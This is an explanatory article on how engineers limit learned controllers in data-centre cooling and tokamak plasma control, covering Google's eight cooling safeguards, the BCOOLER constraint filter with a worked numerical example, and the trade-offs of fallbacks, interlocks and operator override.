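# Safety limits on learned controllers in data-centre cooling and tokamak plasma control

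## What do these controllers do, and what is a safety layer?

A learned controller is a control system whose rule for choosing actions, or whose model of the equipment, was fitted to data or simulation rather than written by hand. Since 2018 learned controllers have run the cooling of several large data centres, the cooling plants of two commercial sites, and the magnets of TCV, a fusion experiment in Lausanne. Their mistakes cost money because servers can overheat, fans and valves can wear out, and an uncontrolled plasma can damage the machine around it. The engineers who installed the controllers therefore added limits, checks and ways of switching them off. The term "safety layer" covers everything that restricts, checks, replaces or stops a learned controller's commands.

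The public record of such deployments is short, and the people who built the systems wrote most of it. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a research review, concludes that deployment evidence for learned cooling control "has not kept pace with algorithmic sophistication". Many published controllers have never run on real equipment. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) cite several earlier studies of cooling controllers trained and tested only in simulation.

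### Feedback and setpoints

The textbook chapter *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* explains feedback control with the usual first example, a thermostat. The householder picks a target temperature, called the setpoint, and a sensor in the thermostat measures the room's temperature. The thermostat opens the furnace's gas valve when the reading falls slightly below the setpoint and closes it when the reading rises slightly above. It needs no separate information about an open window or a cold night, because both affect the reading. The furnace is the actuator, the device that can change the temperature, and control engineers call the house and furnace together the plant.

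A thermostat responds only to its own reading, though, so if it is near a roaring fire, someone working in the study will freeze. The same chapter repeats a joke about a new employee at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to keep a thermometer reading below 300 degrees. The supervisor found the batch dangerously hot and the employee holding the thermometer under a cold tap. Every limit that engineers have placed on a learned controller has the same weakness, because it protects the equipment only as far as the sensor reading tracks the condition that matters.

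Feedback also has drawbacks, and FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a companion page to another control textbook, lists instability among them. A controller that corrects too hard or too late can push the plant further from its target with every correction. One of the most common conventional designs, the PID controller, computes its command from the present error, the accumulated error, and the rate at which the error is changing. Engineers tune the weights on these three terms by hand, usually cautiously.

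Large installations stack these loops. A chiller, the refrigeration machine that cools a building's water, has its own loop that holds the outgoing water at a setpoint, and a controller above it picks that setpoint. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the normal arrangement in commercial buildings, where a rule-based program called the sequence of operations turns machines on and off and gives each one its setpoints. A supervisory controller like this one sets targets for other controllers, while a direct controller drives the actuators, for example by setting a fan's speed or a magnet's voltage.

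The distinction matters for safety mostly because it affects how much time there is to check a command. The supervisory controller that Luo and colleagues built sent a command every five minutes, and the ordinary loops in the chillers and pumps kept working between commands. That interval is long enough for a second computer to check a command, or for a person to notice that something looks odd. TCV's learned controller sends a voltage to each magnet coil every tenth of a millisecond, which leaves time for a small neural network to produce its next output and little else.

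### What the controllers run

Large buildings move heat with air and water. Air handlers, which are big fans with coils of cold water in front of them, blow warm indoor air across the coils, cooling the air and warming the water. Pumps send the warm water to the chiller plant, where the chiller moves the heat into a second loop, the condenser water. An outdoor cooling tower then removes the heat by letting some of that water evaporate. In cold weather, some plants can leave the chiller's compressor off and cool with outside air. A data centre uses much the same loop, with the servers in rows between cold aisles, into which the air handlers blow, and hot aisles, which collect the exhaust. Operators watch the temperature of the cold aisle, since heat slows servers down and can damage them. Most of Meta's data centres, according to its *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center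 cooling optimization* (2024), instead cool with outside air and a water mist, and they allow a fairly wide range of 18 to 30 degrees Celsius. Zhan and colleagues cite an estimate that cooling takes around 30 to 40 per cent of the energy in a typical large data centre. The cooling settings interact in ways that are hard to capture in rules. For example, Luo and colleagues' controller made the condenser water colder than the rules would have, which increased the towers' power use but reduced the chillers' by more.

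A tokamak is a ring-shaped vessel for fusion research in which magnetic fields hold a plasma away from the walls. A plasma is a gas so hot that electrons have come loose from its atoms. It carries an electric current, and a controller changes the plasma's current, position and shape by changing the voltages on the surrounding coils. TCV is a tokamak at the Swiss Plasma Center of EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne. Its vessel is only 1.5 metres high, but according to EUROfusion's glossary entry *TCV*, it has 16 coils for shaping the plasma, far more than other tokamaks, so that physicists can try out unusual shapes. The controller also operates two circuits that drive the plasma current and one fast coil inside the vessel, making 19 coils and circuits in all. Physicists like elongated plasmas because they hold heat better, but these plasmas are unstable. The fields that stretch the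 plasma pull on it from above and below, and once it drifts towards one side, the pull from that side becomes stronger than the pull from the other. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) reports control of a plasma whose vertical instability grew at a rate of 1.4 kilohertz, so an uncorrected drift would more than double within a millisecond. If control fails, it can cause a disruption, a sudden loss of confinement that can damage the tokamak.

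The cooling system changes over minutes and the plasma over fractions of a millisecond. Both controllers have to work from indirect evidence. No instrument on the TCV tokamak measures the plasma's shape directly, so the learned controller relies on 92 magnetic and electrical measurements.

### How a controller learns

Most of these controllers were trained by reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent (the controller) interacts repeatedly with an environment (the plant). At each step the agent receives measurements of the plant's state and picks an action. During training it also receives a number called the reward, which scores the result. The rule that turns measurements into actions is called the policy. In the chiller system of Luo and colleagues, the state was 50 sensor values, the action was 12 setpoints and on/off choices, and the reward was the negative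 of the energy the plant used in the next five minutes.

Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number no greater than 1, sets how much later rewards count. The total includes later rewards because actions have delayed effects. For example, a cooling action that reduces energy use for five minutes may increase it over the hour. Luo and colleagues dropped the discounting and averaged energy use over a fixed period ahead, partly because facility managers found that easier to understand.

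The reward in that example measures only energy use, so an agent would score best by turning the cooling off. Designers therefore have to add limits separately, and these take two forms. An action constraint limits the command, for instance by requiring the chilled-water setpoint to stay between two values, and software can check it before the command goes out. An observation constraint limits what the sensors will later read, such as the maximum temperature in the cold aisle. That reading depends on the weather, the load and the state of the machines as well as on the command, so when the controller acts it can only predict whether the limit will hold.

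Some learned controllers use a learned model of the system and choose commands by ordinary optimisation, rather than with a learned policy. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, a 2018 paper from Google by Lazic, Lu and colleagues, describes one. The controller used a fairly simple linear model, fitted to predict how temperatures and air pressures on a server floor respond to fans and valves. Every 30 seconds, a program used the model to find the best sequence of commands for a short period ahead, carried out the first command, and then started again with fresh measurements.

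Either way, the learning needs experience of the plant, which can come from three sources. The least intrusive is the plant's own logs. Zhan and colleagues trained their controller entirely on historical data, an approach called offline reinforcement learning. Collecting this data adds no risk, but the logs record only what the old controller did, and old controllers tend to repeat a narrow range of actions. The learning algorithm tends to overestimate the value of actions that rarely appear in the logs, and a policy built to maximise those estimates will favour those actions.

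Learning on the live plant fills that gap, since the controller tries things and the sensors show what happens. This is slow, because one building yields about 300 five-minute steps a day, and it means experimenting on real equipment. Lazic and colleagues did this within tight ranges and had a usable model after a few hours. Luo and colleagues started from logs, then retrained every day on data from their own controller.

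Training in a simulator avoids the danger of learning on the real plant and most of the waiting. In *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023) let their agent interact with 1,000 copies of a simulated TCV at once. Meta trained its airflow controller in a physics-based model of the building because a policy still learning on the live plant might break service requirements or overheat something. However, a policy trained in a simulator may exploit, or simply rely on, features that the real plant does not share.

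Builders disagree about whether training on the live system or in a simulator is practical for cooling. Zhan and colleagues say that interacting with the real system during training is nearly impossible and that good simulators are too costly to build, and they conclude that methods of both kinds have had hardly any success in real deployments. Their conclusion seems too strong, because the server-floor trial at Google learned on the live plant, and Meta says a simulator-trained policy has set the airflow in one data-centre region since 2021. Still, live training probably requires an owner willing to lend out a server floor, and simulator training probably requires one who knows the building well enough to simulate it.

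### Where a limit can sit

Limits can be imposed as early as training. On TCV, Degrave and colleagues used termination conditions. If a simulated plasma crossed a limit, for example on coil current, the run ended and the policy took a large penalty. Zhan and colleagues subtracted reward as the cold aisle approached and passed its maximum temperature. Such limits shape the policy only during training because, as Tracey and colleagues point out, nothing computes the reward once the controller is running. The trained network will tend to stay away from the limit, at least in conditions like those of its training, but it does not explicitly check whether, for example, a current exceeds its maximum.

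A limit can also be applied when the controller chooses an action. The controller generates many candidate commands, discards those that break an action constraint or that its model predicts will break an observation constraint, and picks the best of the rest. It therefore checks the limits every time it acts. This filter still depends on the controller's own model, so if the model is wrong about the next hour's temperature, the filter can reject safe commands or let unsafe ones through.

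That is a reason to add a separate check, in different software and preferably on a different machine. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes such a check as one of eight safety mechanisms. Google's learned controller ran in the cloud and sent its chosen actions to the data centre, where the local control system compared them with its own limits before carrying them out. In the trials of Luo and colleagues, the building management system could also modify an action before passing it to the equipment. Any check that rejects or alters unsafe commands during operation is a runtime filter, whether it is inside or outside the controller.

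When filtering is not enough, a fallback controller takes over. This is the conventional controller that runs the plant when the learned one is off, and in cooling it is normally the same set of rules that ran the plant before. The learned controller must hand the plant back in a state the fallback can handle. This is rarely a problem in cooling, because water and air warm up slowly, but an elongated plasma leaves much less room for error. In the TCV experiments, a conventional controller formed each plasma and held it until the learned one took over. The handover came at a time fixed in advance, while the plasma was still nearly round and easy to control.

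An interlock is a blunter, separate protection system that stops equipment when a limit is crossed, whatever the controller commands. A household furnace typically has one, a switch that shuts off the gas if the furnace gets too hot, even while the thermostat is still calling for heat. An interlock doesn't depend on how the controller works, so it is as useful against a neural network as against a stuck relay. But it protects only the machine it is attached to. If an interlock shuts down a chiller to prevent damage to it, the servers the chiller was cooling start to warm up.

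The last safeguard is operator override, the ability of human staff to end the learned controller's authority at any time. Gamble and Gao present it as the most important of Google's safeguards. It suits a plant that gets new commands every five minutes. It is of little use during a TCV discharge, which lasts at most 2.6 seconds when the plasma's own current does the heating, according to the Austrian Academy of Sciences. The plasma is gone before anyone in the control room can notice a problem and press a button, so people there make their decisions before and after the shot.

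The number of these places the engineers could use depended a good deal on what the controller controlled and how fast it acted. The main deployments are below, in order of publication.

| Account | Year published | Facility | What the controller set | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble and Gao | 2018 | Several Google data centres | Cooling plant | Every 5 minutes |
| Lazic and colleagues | 2018 | Server floor of one large data centre | Fan speeds and water valves of the air handlers | Every 30 seconds |
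| Degrave and colleagues | 2022 | TCV tokamak, Lausanne | Voltages of 19 magnet coils | 10,000 times a second |
| Luo and colleagues | 2022 | A university campus and a mixed-use commercial building | Chiller-plant setpoints and on/off switching | Every 5 minutes |
| Tracey and colleagues | 2023 | TCV tokamak, Lausanne | Voltages of 19 magnet coils | 10,000 times a second |
| Meta | 2024 (pilot from 2021) | One Meta data-centre region | Setpoint for supply airflow | Interval not given |
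| Zhan and colleagues | 2025 | A large commercial data centre | Fan speeds and water valves of the air-cooling units | Sensor data every 2 to 5 minutes |

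## How did Google keep its autonomous cooling system within limits?

### From advice to direct control

Google started with a model that only made predictions. Jim Gao, one of its data-centre engineers, trained a neural network on operating data to predict power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a data centre's total energy use to the energy its computing equipment uses. A PUE of 1.1 means that cooling, electrical losses and other overheads add 10 per cent to the computing equipment's energy use. In *Machine Learning Applications for Data Center Optimization*, Gao (2014) reported an average error of 0.4 per cent at a PUE of 1.1.

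By 2016 Gao and Richard Evans of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, had a system that recommended actions to human operators, who vetted them and made the changes themselves. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes three groups of neural networks, all trained on logs from thousands of sensors. One group predicted the PUE that would follow from a set of actions. The other two predicted the data centre's temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that the recommended actions would not push either past its limit.

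In a test on a live data centre, the recommendations cut cooling energy by 40 per cent. The published evidence is a graph of one typical day, in which PUE falls when the recommendations are on and rises again when they are off. Switching a system on and off is a better test than comparing this year with last year, but one day at one site is very little evidence. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) reports that Lazic and colleagues, who ran a separate experiment on a Google server floor, criticised the claim for its lack of peer review and reproducibility.

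Operators told DeepMind that they had learned some new practices from the advice, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines. But following it took too much effort and supervision, and they asked whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work. Another reason to automate, according to Dan Fuenffinger, an operator quoted by VentureBeat, was that it allowed finer and more frequent adjustments with fewer mistakes.

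According to Google, the people supervising the system asked for it to be made autonomous. Autonomy also removed a safeguard. In 2016, someone who knew the plant reviewed every recommendation and could reject it, even for a reason nobody had written down. The 2018 system acted directly, so its designers needed other ways to catch bad commands, of which Gamble and Gao list eight.

### One five-minute cycle

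Every five minutes, the system sent a snapshot of the plant's sensor readings to Google's cloud, where neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. Gamble and Gao put the number of possible actions in the billions. The software discarded low-confidence actions and those that broke its safety constraints. From the rest, it chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use and sent it to the data centre. The local control system checked the command against its own constraints and carried it out if it passed.

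*Optimizing data center controls using neural networks* (Evans, Gao and colleagues, 2020), a DeepMind patent, describes some of the steps. DeepMind applied for it in January 2017, between the two systems, so the method may differ from the software that ran in 2018. The method first checks every candidate combination of settings against each operating limit in turn. For a limit on temperature over the next hour, for example, networks specific to that limit predict the temperature under each candidate, and the method removes any candidate whose prediction fails the threshold. A second set of networks then predicts the efficiency of the remaining candidates.

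The method removes the candidates that fail before comparing the rest on efficiency, so it rejects a candidate that fails, however much energy it would save. A controller that only subtracts a penalty for overheating can accept overheating to save energy if the penalty is too small.

### Checks before a command takes effect

Uncertainty estimation guards against the over-optimistic predictions that learned models tend to make for actions that rarely appear in the logs. A search through billions of candidate actions for the lowest predicted energy use is quite likely to choose one whose energy use the model has underestimated.

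The patent describes using an ensemble of networks that predict the same quantity but were trained on different samples of the data or have different designs. Suppose three networks predict a PUE of 1.10, 1.10 and 1.11 for one combination, and 1.03, 1.09 and 1.17 for another. The second has a slightly better average, but its predictions vary so much that the average means little. The patent's cautious ranking method marks down combinations with widely varying predictions, so the first would probably rank higher. Gamble and Gao say the 2018 system eliminated low-confidence actions altogether, but they do not give the cut-off or the method for calculating confidence.

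If the system did use an ensemble, this safeguard depended on the networks disagreeing when their predictions were wrong. Networks trained on the same plant's logs are all affected by the same gaps and errors in the data. If a temperature sensor has always read two degrees low, for example, every network has learned from the false readings, and they may all make the same wrong prediction.

The second safeguard, two-layer verification, checks the chosen command first in the cloud, against a list of constraints defined by the operators, and then on site, against the local control system's own constraints. The local check can catch a bad command caused by a bug in the cloud software, an error in transmission, or an out-of-date list in the cloud. It would also limit what an intruder could do after taking over the cloud service. For faults like these, the two checks are close to independent because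 they run on different computers in different places.

The two checks are much less independent when the limits themselves are wrong. Gamble and Gao say that the local check leaves operators in "full control of the operating boundaries", which suggests that the operators supplied both lists of limits. If they believed that a pump could safely run slower than it can, both lists would probably contain the same wrong number. If they never thought to limit how often a chiller may restart, neither check would enforce such a limit.

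Suppose, for illustration, that each check misses one bad command in a hundred. If the misses were independent, only one in 10,000 would get past both checks. But if half of each check's misses come from a gap that the two lists share, about one in 200 would get through. A second list helps more if somebody else draws it up from other evidence, such as the manufacturer's ratings for each machine.

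Another likely limitation is that the on-site system could check only the command itself, for instance whether a setpoint lay inside its allowed range. Checking an observation constraint, such as a maximum temperature an hour from now, requires a prediction, and the networks that made the predictions were in the cloud. If the on-site system could not check these constraints, which were the hardest to meet, then only the cloud system checked them before a command was carried out.

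### When a limit is crossed anyway

The next mechanism is continuous monitoring, which checks whether the plant is violating its safety constraints while the learned controller is in charge. It relies on accurate sensor readings rather than the networks' predictions, so it can detect violations caused by a wrong prediction or a failed pump. It can only detect a violation after it has happened. That is acceptable in a plant that warms slowly, provided the operators set the limit some way short of the point where servers would be harmed.

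A detected violation triggers automatic failover to what Gamble and Gao call a neutral state. This covers bad commands sent when no operator is watching, but it works only if the neutral state is safe in the conditions that caused the violation. Gamble and Gao don't define the neutral state, but presumably it means settings that keep the servers cool and aren't chosen to save energy.

Switching from the learned controller to the conventional one can itself disturb the plant. Suppose the learned controller has been running the plant with unusually cold water and a low flow, and the conventional settings call for warmer water and a high flow. Changing every setpoint at once would make the chillers, pumps and valves all adjust at the same time, and their control loops could disturb one another. Smooth transfer, the next item on Google's list, prevents such sudden changes. It also slows the exit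 from a state that may already be unsafe, so someone has to decide how gradual the transfer should be.

After the learned controller exits, the fallback controller runs the plant using conventional rules and heuristics. This is reassuring because Google's data centres had run without a learned controller in direct command until 2017. In *The intelligent loop*, an analysis for the data-centre advisory body Uptime Institute, Talib (2025) asks whether AI should be mission-critical or whether a plant should be able to run safely, though less efficiently, without it. Google's 2018 design clearly takes the second approach. However, the plant will remain able to run safely without AI only if staff update the rules as they replace machines and add servers, and rules that rarely run are easy to neglect.

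Luo and colleagues report that in the commercial buildings DeepMind worked on later, an operator had to flip a switch before the learned controller could resume after staff had disabled it by hand. Google published no such rule for its data centres. A controller that could resume by itself after a failover might cross the same limit again, and the plant would swing between two sets of settings.

Because Google runs the neural networks in the cloud, a dropped connection would leave the plant with its last commands while the weather and the servers' workload changed. Constant communication between the cloud and the plant quickly reveals a lost connection, so that the local system can take over. It is less useful for detecting bad data, since a sensor stuck at one value can still report on time every five minutes. Talib adds that the layer connecting the AI to the building's controls also needs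 to be resilient, because its failure could disrupt the plant.

The eighth mechanism is human override. Operators could leave AI control at any time, and their decision superseded any action the system had chosen. Override is the only listed mechanism that can handle a failure nobody foresaw, because a person can object to an action without having a rule against it. But the person has to notice the problem and judge it correctly, which the system's successes made harder.

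Several of the system's good decisions looked wrong at first. During a tornado watch, it changed the cooling settings at a data centre in the American Midwest in a way that the operators found counterintuitive. On closer scrutiny, the change proved right for saving energy in those conditions, according to Structured Cabling News' *Google is Switching to a Self-Driving Data Center Management System* (2018), which relays a report by Data Center Knowledge. In written answers for Trellis' *Why Google is ready to entrust energy management to AI*, Gao said the system had also suggested reducing the flow of the water that carries heat away, when conventional thinking was to increase it.

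Overriding every surprising command would lose some of the savings, but an operator who had seen a few surprises turn out well might let a real fault through. Workload also mattered, because the system sent a command every five minutes, or 288 a day, and these operators had asked for automation partly because supervision took too much of their time. In practice, they probably used the override mainly to stop the system after something had looked wrong for a while, and much less to review individual commands.

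### What the caution cost

Google also restricted the learned controller in a simpler way. Gamble and Gao say they deliberately confined it to a narrower operating regime to put safety and reliability ahead of energy savings. They planned to widen the boundaries as the technology matured. Such a margin is useful because it doesn't require engineers to know what might go wrong. If the controller can't move a setpoint close to the edge of what the plant tolerates, a moderately wrong prediction or limit does no harm.

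Google did not say how much more energy the system used because of the narrow range. Subtracting the 2018 saving of about 30 per cent from the 2016 saving of 40 per cent does not give the answer, because the two figures measure different things. The 2016 figure is a reduction in cooling energy during a test, while the 2018 figure is an improvement in kilowatts per ton, the power a plant draws for each unit of cooling it delivers, relative to the plant's own history.

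The system's efficiency, measured in kilowatts per ton, was 12 per cent better than the historical baseline when autonomous control began and around 30 per cent better nine months later. Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to more training data, which their graph shows growing from roughly 12 million examples in September 2017 to more than 80 million in July 2018.

More data is a plausible explanation, but the comparison can't rule out others. The baseline is the plant's performance before AI control, and no conventional controller ran on alternate days. Kilowatts per ton corrects for how much heat the servers gave off but not for the weather, and cooling water takes less energy on a cold day. The graph plots a trailing twelve-month figure, which would even out the seasons after a full year of autonomous control, but Google had only some months of it. Luo and colleagues saw the savings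 of their own controller rise over time and listed better learning, software fixes and autumn weather as possible reasons. The 2018 system probably saved a worthwhile amount of energy, and Trellis reports Gao's statement that it was live in multiple data centres with more to follow. The exact figure of 30 per cent is less certain.

The safety record is harder to judge. Gamble and Gao say the system was "operating safely and dependably", and they report no harm to servers or equipment. They did not publish the limits or the numbers of failovers, human overrides and commands refused by the local check. *DCIM and DeepMind take 2 AI to control Google's data center cooling* (2018), an article in the trade magazine *Electronics Cooling*, noted that much of Google's data remained unpublished.

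Those counts would show an outsider which safeguards were having an effect. If the local check rejected a command every week, the cloud software was letting bad commands through and the second layer was catching them. If it never rejected one, either the first layer was very good or the two lists were so alike that the second could add nothing. A long run without failovers is just as ambiguous, since it could come from a cautious controller or from loose limits. The published record shows only that Google ran the whole package for some months and reported no accident, which is not enough to rank the eight mechanisms.

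### Was it reinforcement learning?

Gamble and Gao describe networks that predict the results of possible actions, and a program that picks the best action. They never call this reinforcement learning, though people often cite the system as an early success of reinforcement learning on real equipment. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, does not count Google's data-centre cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source showing that the controller was more than predictive control. Rawat is not entirely consistent, since the same passage describes the later building controller as an extension of "earlier reinforcement learning for Google data-center cooling".

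Luo and colleagues, most of whom worked at DeepMind or Google, have been less hesitant. They call the core of their building controller a reinforcement-learning algorithm and say it is similar to the one that controlled cooling in Google's data centres. The differences they name are that their controller had several chillers to manage, which meant many more possible actions and more constraints, and that demand for cooling varies more in a commercial building than in a data centre. This comes close to the primary source that Rawat asks for, but it is a statement about similarity made four years later, not a description of the 2018 software.

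The method in the patent could reasonably be called either reinforcement learning or prediction plus search. Evans and colleagues train their efficiency networks to predict PUE at a later time, for example an hour after the plant was in a given state. A controller that acts every five minutes will have sent about a dozen commands by then. The networks therefore estimate the PUE that will result if the controller takes a given action now and then carries on as usual, which is roughly what reinforcement-learning researchers call an action value. The method then picks the action with the best estimate, records what happened and retrains the networks on the result. Repeating those steps is a basic form of reinforcement learning. But the method scores one combination of settings at a time and never plans a sequence, so a control engineer could reasonably call it prediction plus search. If the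 2018 system worked in much this way, "reinforcement learning" is a defensible name for it, though Google's own account does not establish that the name is correct.

For safety, what the system is called matters less than whether it explored. A system explores when it chooses an action because the outcome is uncertain, in order to learn from it. This produces better data, but it means experimenting on a plant that servers depend on. The patent allows for exploring or avoiding it, since one version of its ranking penalises candidates on which the networks disagree and another promotes them. The later building controller did explore on a small share of its steps. Gamble and Gao's statement that low-confidence actions were eliminated suggests that the data-centre system explored little, if at all, but does not rule out exploration.

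### Present use

Recent information about the system comes from outside Google. In August 2025, Talib listed it among systems in live use and said that it adjusts chiller staging (which chillers run, and when), pump speeds and airflow, with savings of up to 30 per cent. The five-minute interval and the 30 per cent both match the 2018 announcement, so Talib may be repeating old figures rather than giving fresh evidence. The mention of chiller staging doesn't fit the older accounts, since Luo and colleagues wrote in 2022 that their building controller added control over the number of running chillers to the data-centre work. Either Google has since given its system more to control, or one of the descriptions is imprecise.

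Google does not seem to have said publicly in 2025 or 2026 where the system runs or whether the eight mechanisms are still in place. Its older savings figures still circulate. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) calls the 2016 result the industry's best-known benchmark, but warns that such figures are not always comparable and may be of little use to operators estimating savings at their own sites.

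## How does a controller reject unsafe actions before it acts?

The fullest public account of this kind of filter is by Luo and colleagues, who describe a controller called BCOOLER. DeepMind and Google built it and tried it on two commercial sites with Trane, a supplier of building management systems. One site was a chiller plant that cooled several buildings on a university campus, and the other was a building with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Luo and colleagues give the formula, the settings and most of the reasoning, which Gamble and Gao left out of their account of the data-centre system.

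### The optimisation problem

BCOOLER's policy is meant to solve a constrained optimisation problem:

maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

subject to x ≤ aₜ ≤ y at every step t

and c(sₜ, sₜ₊₁, …, sₜ₊ₕ) ≤ u

The first line is the expected total reward, where the reward is the negative of the plant's energy use. The second line constrains the actions. The command at step t, aₜ, is a list of 12 settings, and x and y are the lowest and highest values each setting may take. At one site, for example, a chiller's water-temperature setpoint had to lie between 40 and 52 degrees Fahrenheit (about 4 to 11 Celsius).

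The third line gives the observation constraints. BCOOLER had 24 of them. The terms in s are the sensor readings from now until h steps ahead. The function c reduces them to one number, such as the highest reading of a particular thermometer, and that number must not exceed the limit u.

Designers of learned building controllers typically turn such limits into penalties in the reward, as Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues found in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* (2025), a review of 104 papers on field tests. Luo and colleagues decided against this because they found it very hard to get specific penalty values from the people who ran the buildings. A facility manager can say that the chilled water must stay below 45 degrees Fahrenheit, but probably can't say how many kilowatt-hours of savings would justify letting it reach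 46. The engineers also couldn't promise that a limit on future readings would always hold, only that BCOOLER would respect the observation constraints if its forecasts were correct.

### Building the shortlist

Every five minutes, BCOOLER generates many candidate commands. Some settings are continuous, like a temperature or a flow rate, and others are whole numbers, like how many pumps to run. Even with only four values for each continuous setting, there are on the order of ten million combinations, and BCOOLER has about a minute to make a decision after receiving new sensor readings.

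The program builds candidates one setting at a time and drops any value that breaks an action constraint before moving to the next. Suppose a constraint requires at least as many condenser pumps as chillers. Once a partial candidate has three chillers, the program never builds the versions with one or two pumps. This leaves around 100,000 candidates. If more remain, the program keeps a random sample of about that size.

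For the continuous settings, the program draws more values close to the current one than far from it, so most candidates are small adjustments. It includes a few large changes in case the plant needs one.

Every candidate on this shortlist satisfies the action constraints, however badly the neural networks perform, because no network has been used yet. Luo and colleagues gave this as one reason for searching through candidates. The usual alternative is a policy network, which outputs a command directly, but they thought it would be difficult to build one whose outputs met all the constraints at once.

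BCOOLER's engineers kept the decisions with the longest-lasting effects out of the learned part of the controller, so the filter did not have to check them. They wrote rules for how many chillers to run, based on what experts considered safe and on the plant's history, and the learned part optimised the other settings around that number. The rules were needed because chillers were not supposed to turn on and off more than once every two hours. Switching one off was therefore safe only if the others could provide enough cooling for the next two hours, and BCOOLER's networks looked only 15 minutes ahead. The engineers left the order in which the chillers take turns out of the system altogether, because its effects last for weeks.

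### Ten forecasts for each candidate

BCOOLER next forecasts what each candidate action would do. It feeds the action's 12 settings and 50 current sensor values into a neural network, which returns 25 numbers. One is the plant's average power use over the next 15 minutes. The other 24 correspond to the observation constraints, and forecast the highest reading in that period for each upper limit and the lowest for each lower limit.

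The networks learn these forecasts from the plant's records. For each past step, the training data pair the readings and the command with the highest (or lowest) reading that followed. The forecast therefore estimates how high (or low) a reading will go if the controller sends a given command now and then acts much as it did in the records. The controller may act differently, but over 15 minutes, which is three steps, the effect on the reading is probably small. A command can also pass a 15-minute test but leave the plant with no safe command at minute 20. The theory of safe sets addresses this problem.

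BCOOLER does this with ten networks. They have the same design and learn from the same data, but each starts from different random weights and receives the data in a different order. For every candidate and every constrained reading, the program calculates the mean of the ten forecasts, μ, and their standard deviation, σ, which measures how far the networks disagree. It keeps a candidate only if

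μ + ασ ≤ u

for each upper limit. The number α sets how much weight disagreement gets, and Luo and colleagues set it to 1. For a lower limit the test presumably runs the other way, with μ − ασ at or above the limit. A candidate on which the networks agree can come close to the limit, while one on which they disagree has to stay further away.

The program then ranks the remaining candidates and usually picks the one with the lowest μ + ασ for power use, so disagreement counts against a candidate here too. This is milder than what Gamble and Gao described, because an uncertain saving lowers a candidate's rank without disqualifying it.

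BCOOLER explores on 5 per cent of steps, or about 14 times a day. On those steps it subtracts the spread from the forecast power instead of adding it, which favours candidates whose energy use might turn out to be much lower than the average forecast. It then picks a candidate at random, with better-scoring ones more likely to be chosen. Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues, several of whom also worked on BCOOLER, write in *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that engineers must negotiate the exploration schedule with the facility, which often wants the controller to stop experimenting soon.

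### One decision, with numbers

Suppose the chilled water must not exceed 7.0 degrees Celsius, and three candidates remain after the action constraints. The numbers are invented.

| Candidate | Forecast peak temperature (μ) | Spread (σ) | μ + σ | Forecast power | Spread | Power plus spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.7 °C | 0.1 | 6.8 °C | 410 kW | 5 | 415 kW |
| B | 6.7 °C | 0.4 | 7.1 °C | 380 kW | 10 | 390 kW |
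| C | 6.6 °C | 0.2 | 6.8 °C | 400 kW | 25 | 425 kW |

Candidate B clearly uses the least power, and its average forecast peak is 6.7 degrees, the same as A's. But B's forecasts vary more. For A, five networks forecast a peak of 6.6 degrees and five forecast 6.8, whereas for B five forecast 6.3 and five forecast 7.1, which is over the limit. Adding the spread to the average brings B to 7.1 degrees, so the program discards it regardless of its power use.

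That leaves A and C. C's average power is lower, but the networks disagree more about it, so A wins by 415 to 425.

On an exploring step the comparison reverses, because the figures become 410 − 5 = 405 kilowatts for A and 400 − 25 = 375 for C. Luo and colleagues make the probability of choosing each candidate proportional to e^(−βx), where x is the candidate's figure and β is 0.01. If x is in kilowatts, C has a 57 per cent chance and A has 43. B has no chance, because the filter removes it before the program decides whether to explore. Exploration in BCOOLER therefore applies to the energy forecasts, while the temperature forecasts are still treated cautiously.

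If the five optimistic networks' predictions for B are correct, this caution makes the plant use 30 kilowatts more than it needs to. And since BCOOLER never tries B, it gets no direct evidence that B is fine. A candidate between A and B that passes the test can help. Once BCOOLER has tried it, the next day's retraining includes the result, and the networks' predictions for B may then differ less, which would shrink the margin. The filter therefore lets the controller move into unfamiliar settings in small steps.

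### What does a margin of one standard deviation buy?

If σ were the standard deviation of the forecast's error and the errors were Gaussian, an action exactly at the boundary, with μ + σ = u, would break the limit about 16 per cent of the time, because the actual peak would be more than one standard deviation above the forecast that often. Raising α to 2 would cut this to 2.3 per cent, and raising it to 3 would cut it to about 0.1 per cent, but each increase would also discard more candidates that were safe and cheap.

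Most candidates lie well inside the boundary and carry less risk than this, but the program selects the passing candidate that uses the least energy. Where warmer water or a lower flow saves energy, that candidate will tend to be close to a limit, and may be close to several. An action at the boundary of three limits with independent errors would have about a 40 per cent chance of breaking at least one. With 100,000 candidates, some will pass only because the networks have underestimated the peak.

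A risk of that size may have been reasonable in these two buildings. Luo and colleagues say a small amount of violation was acceptable, and chilled water that is slightly too warm for a few minutes does little harm to a lecture hall. An operator would want a larger α for a limit that protects a machine.

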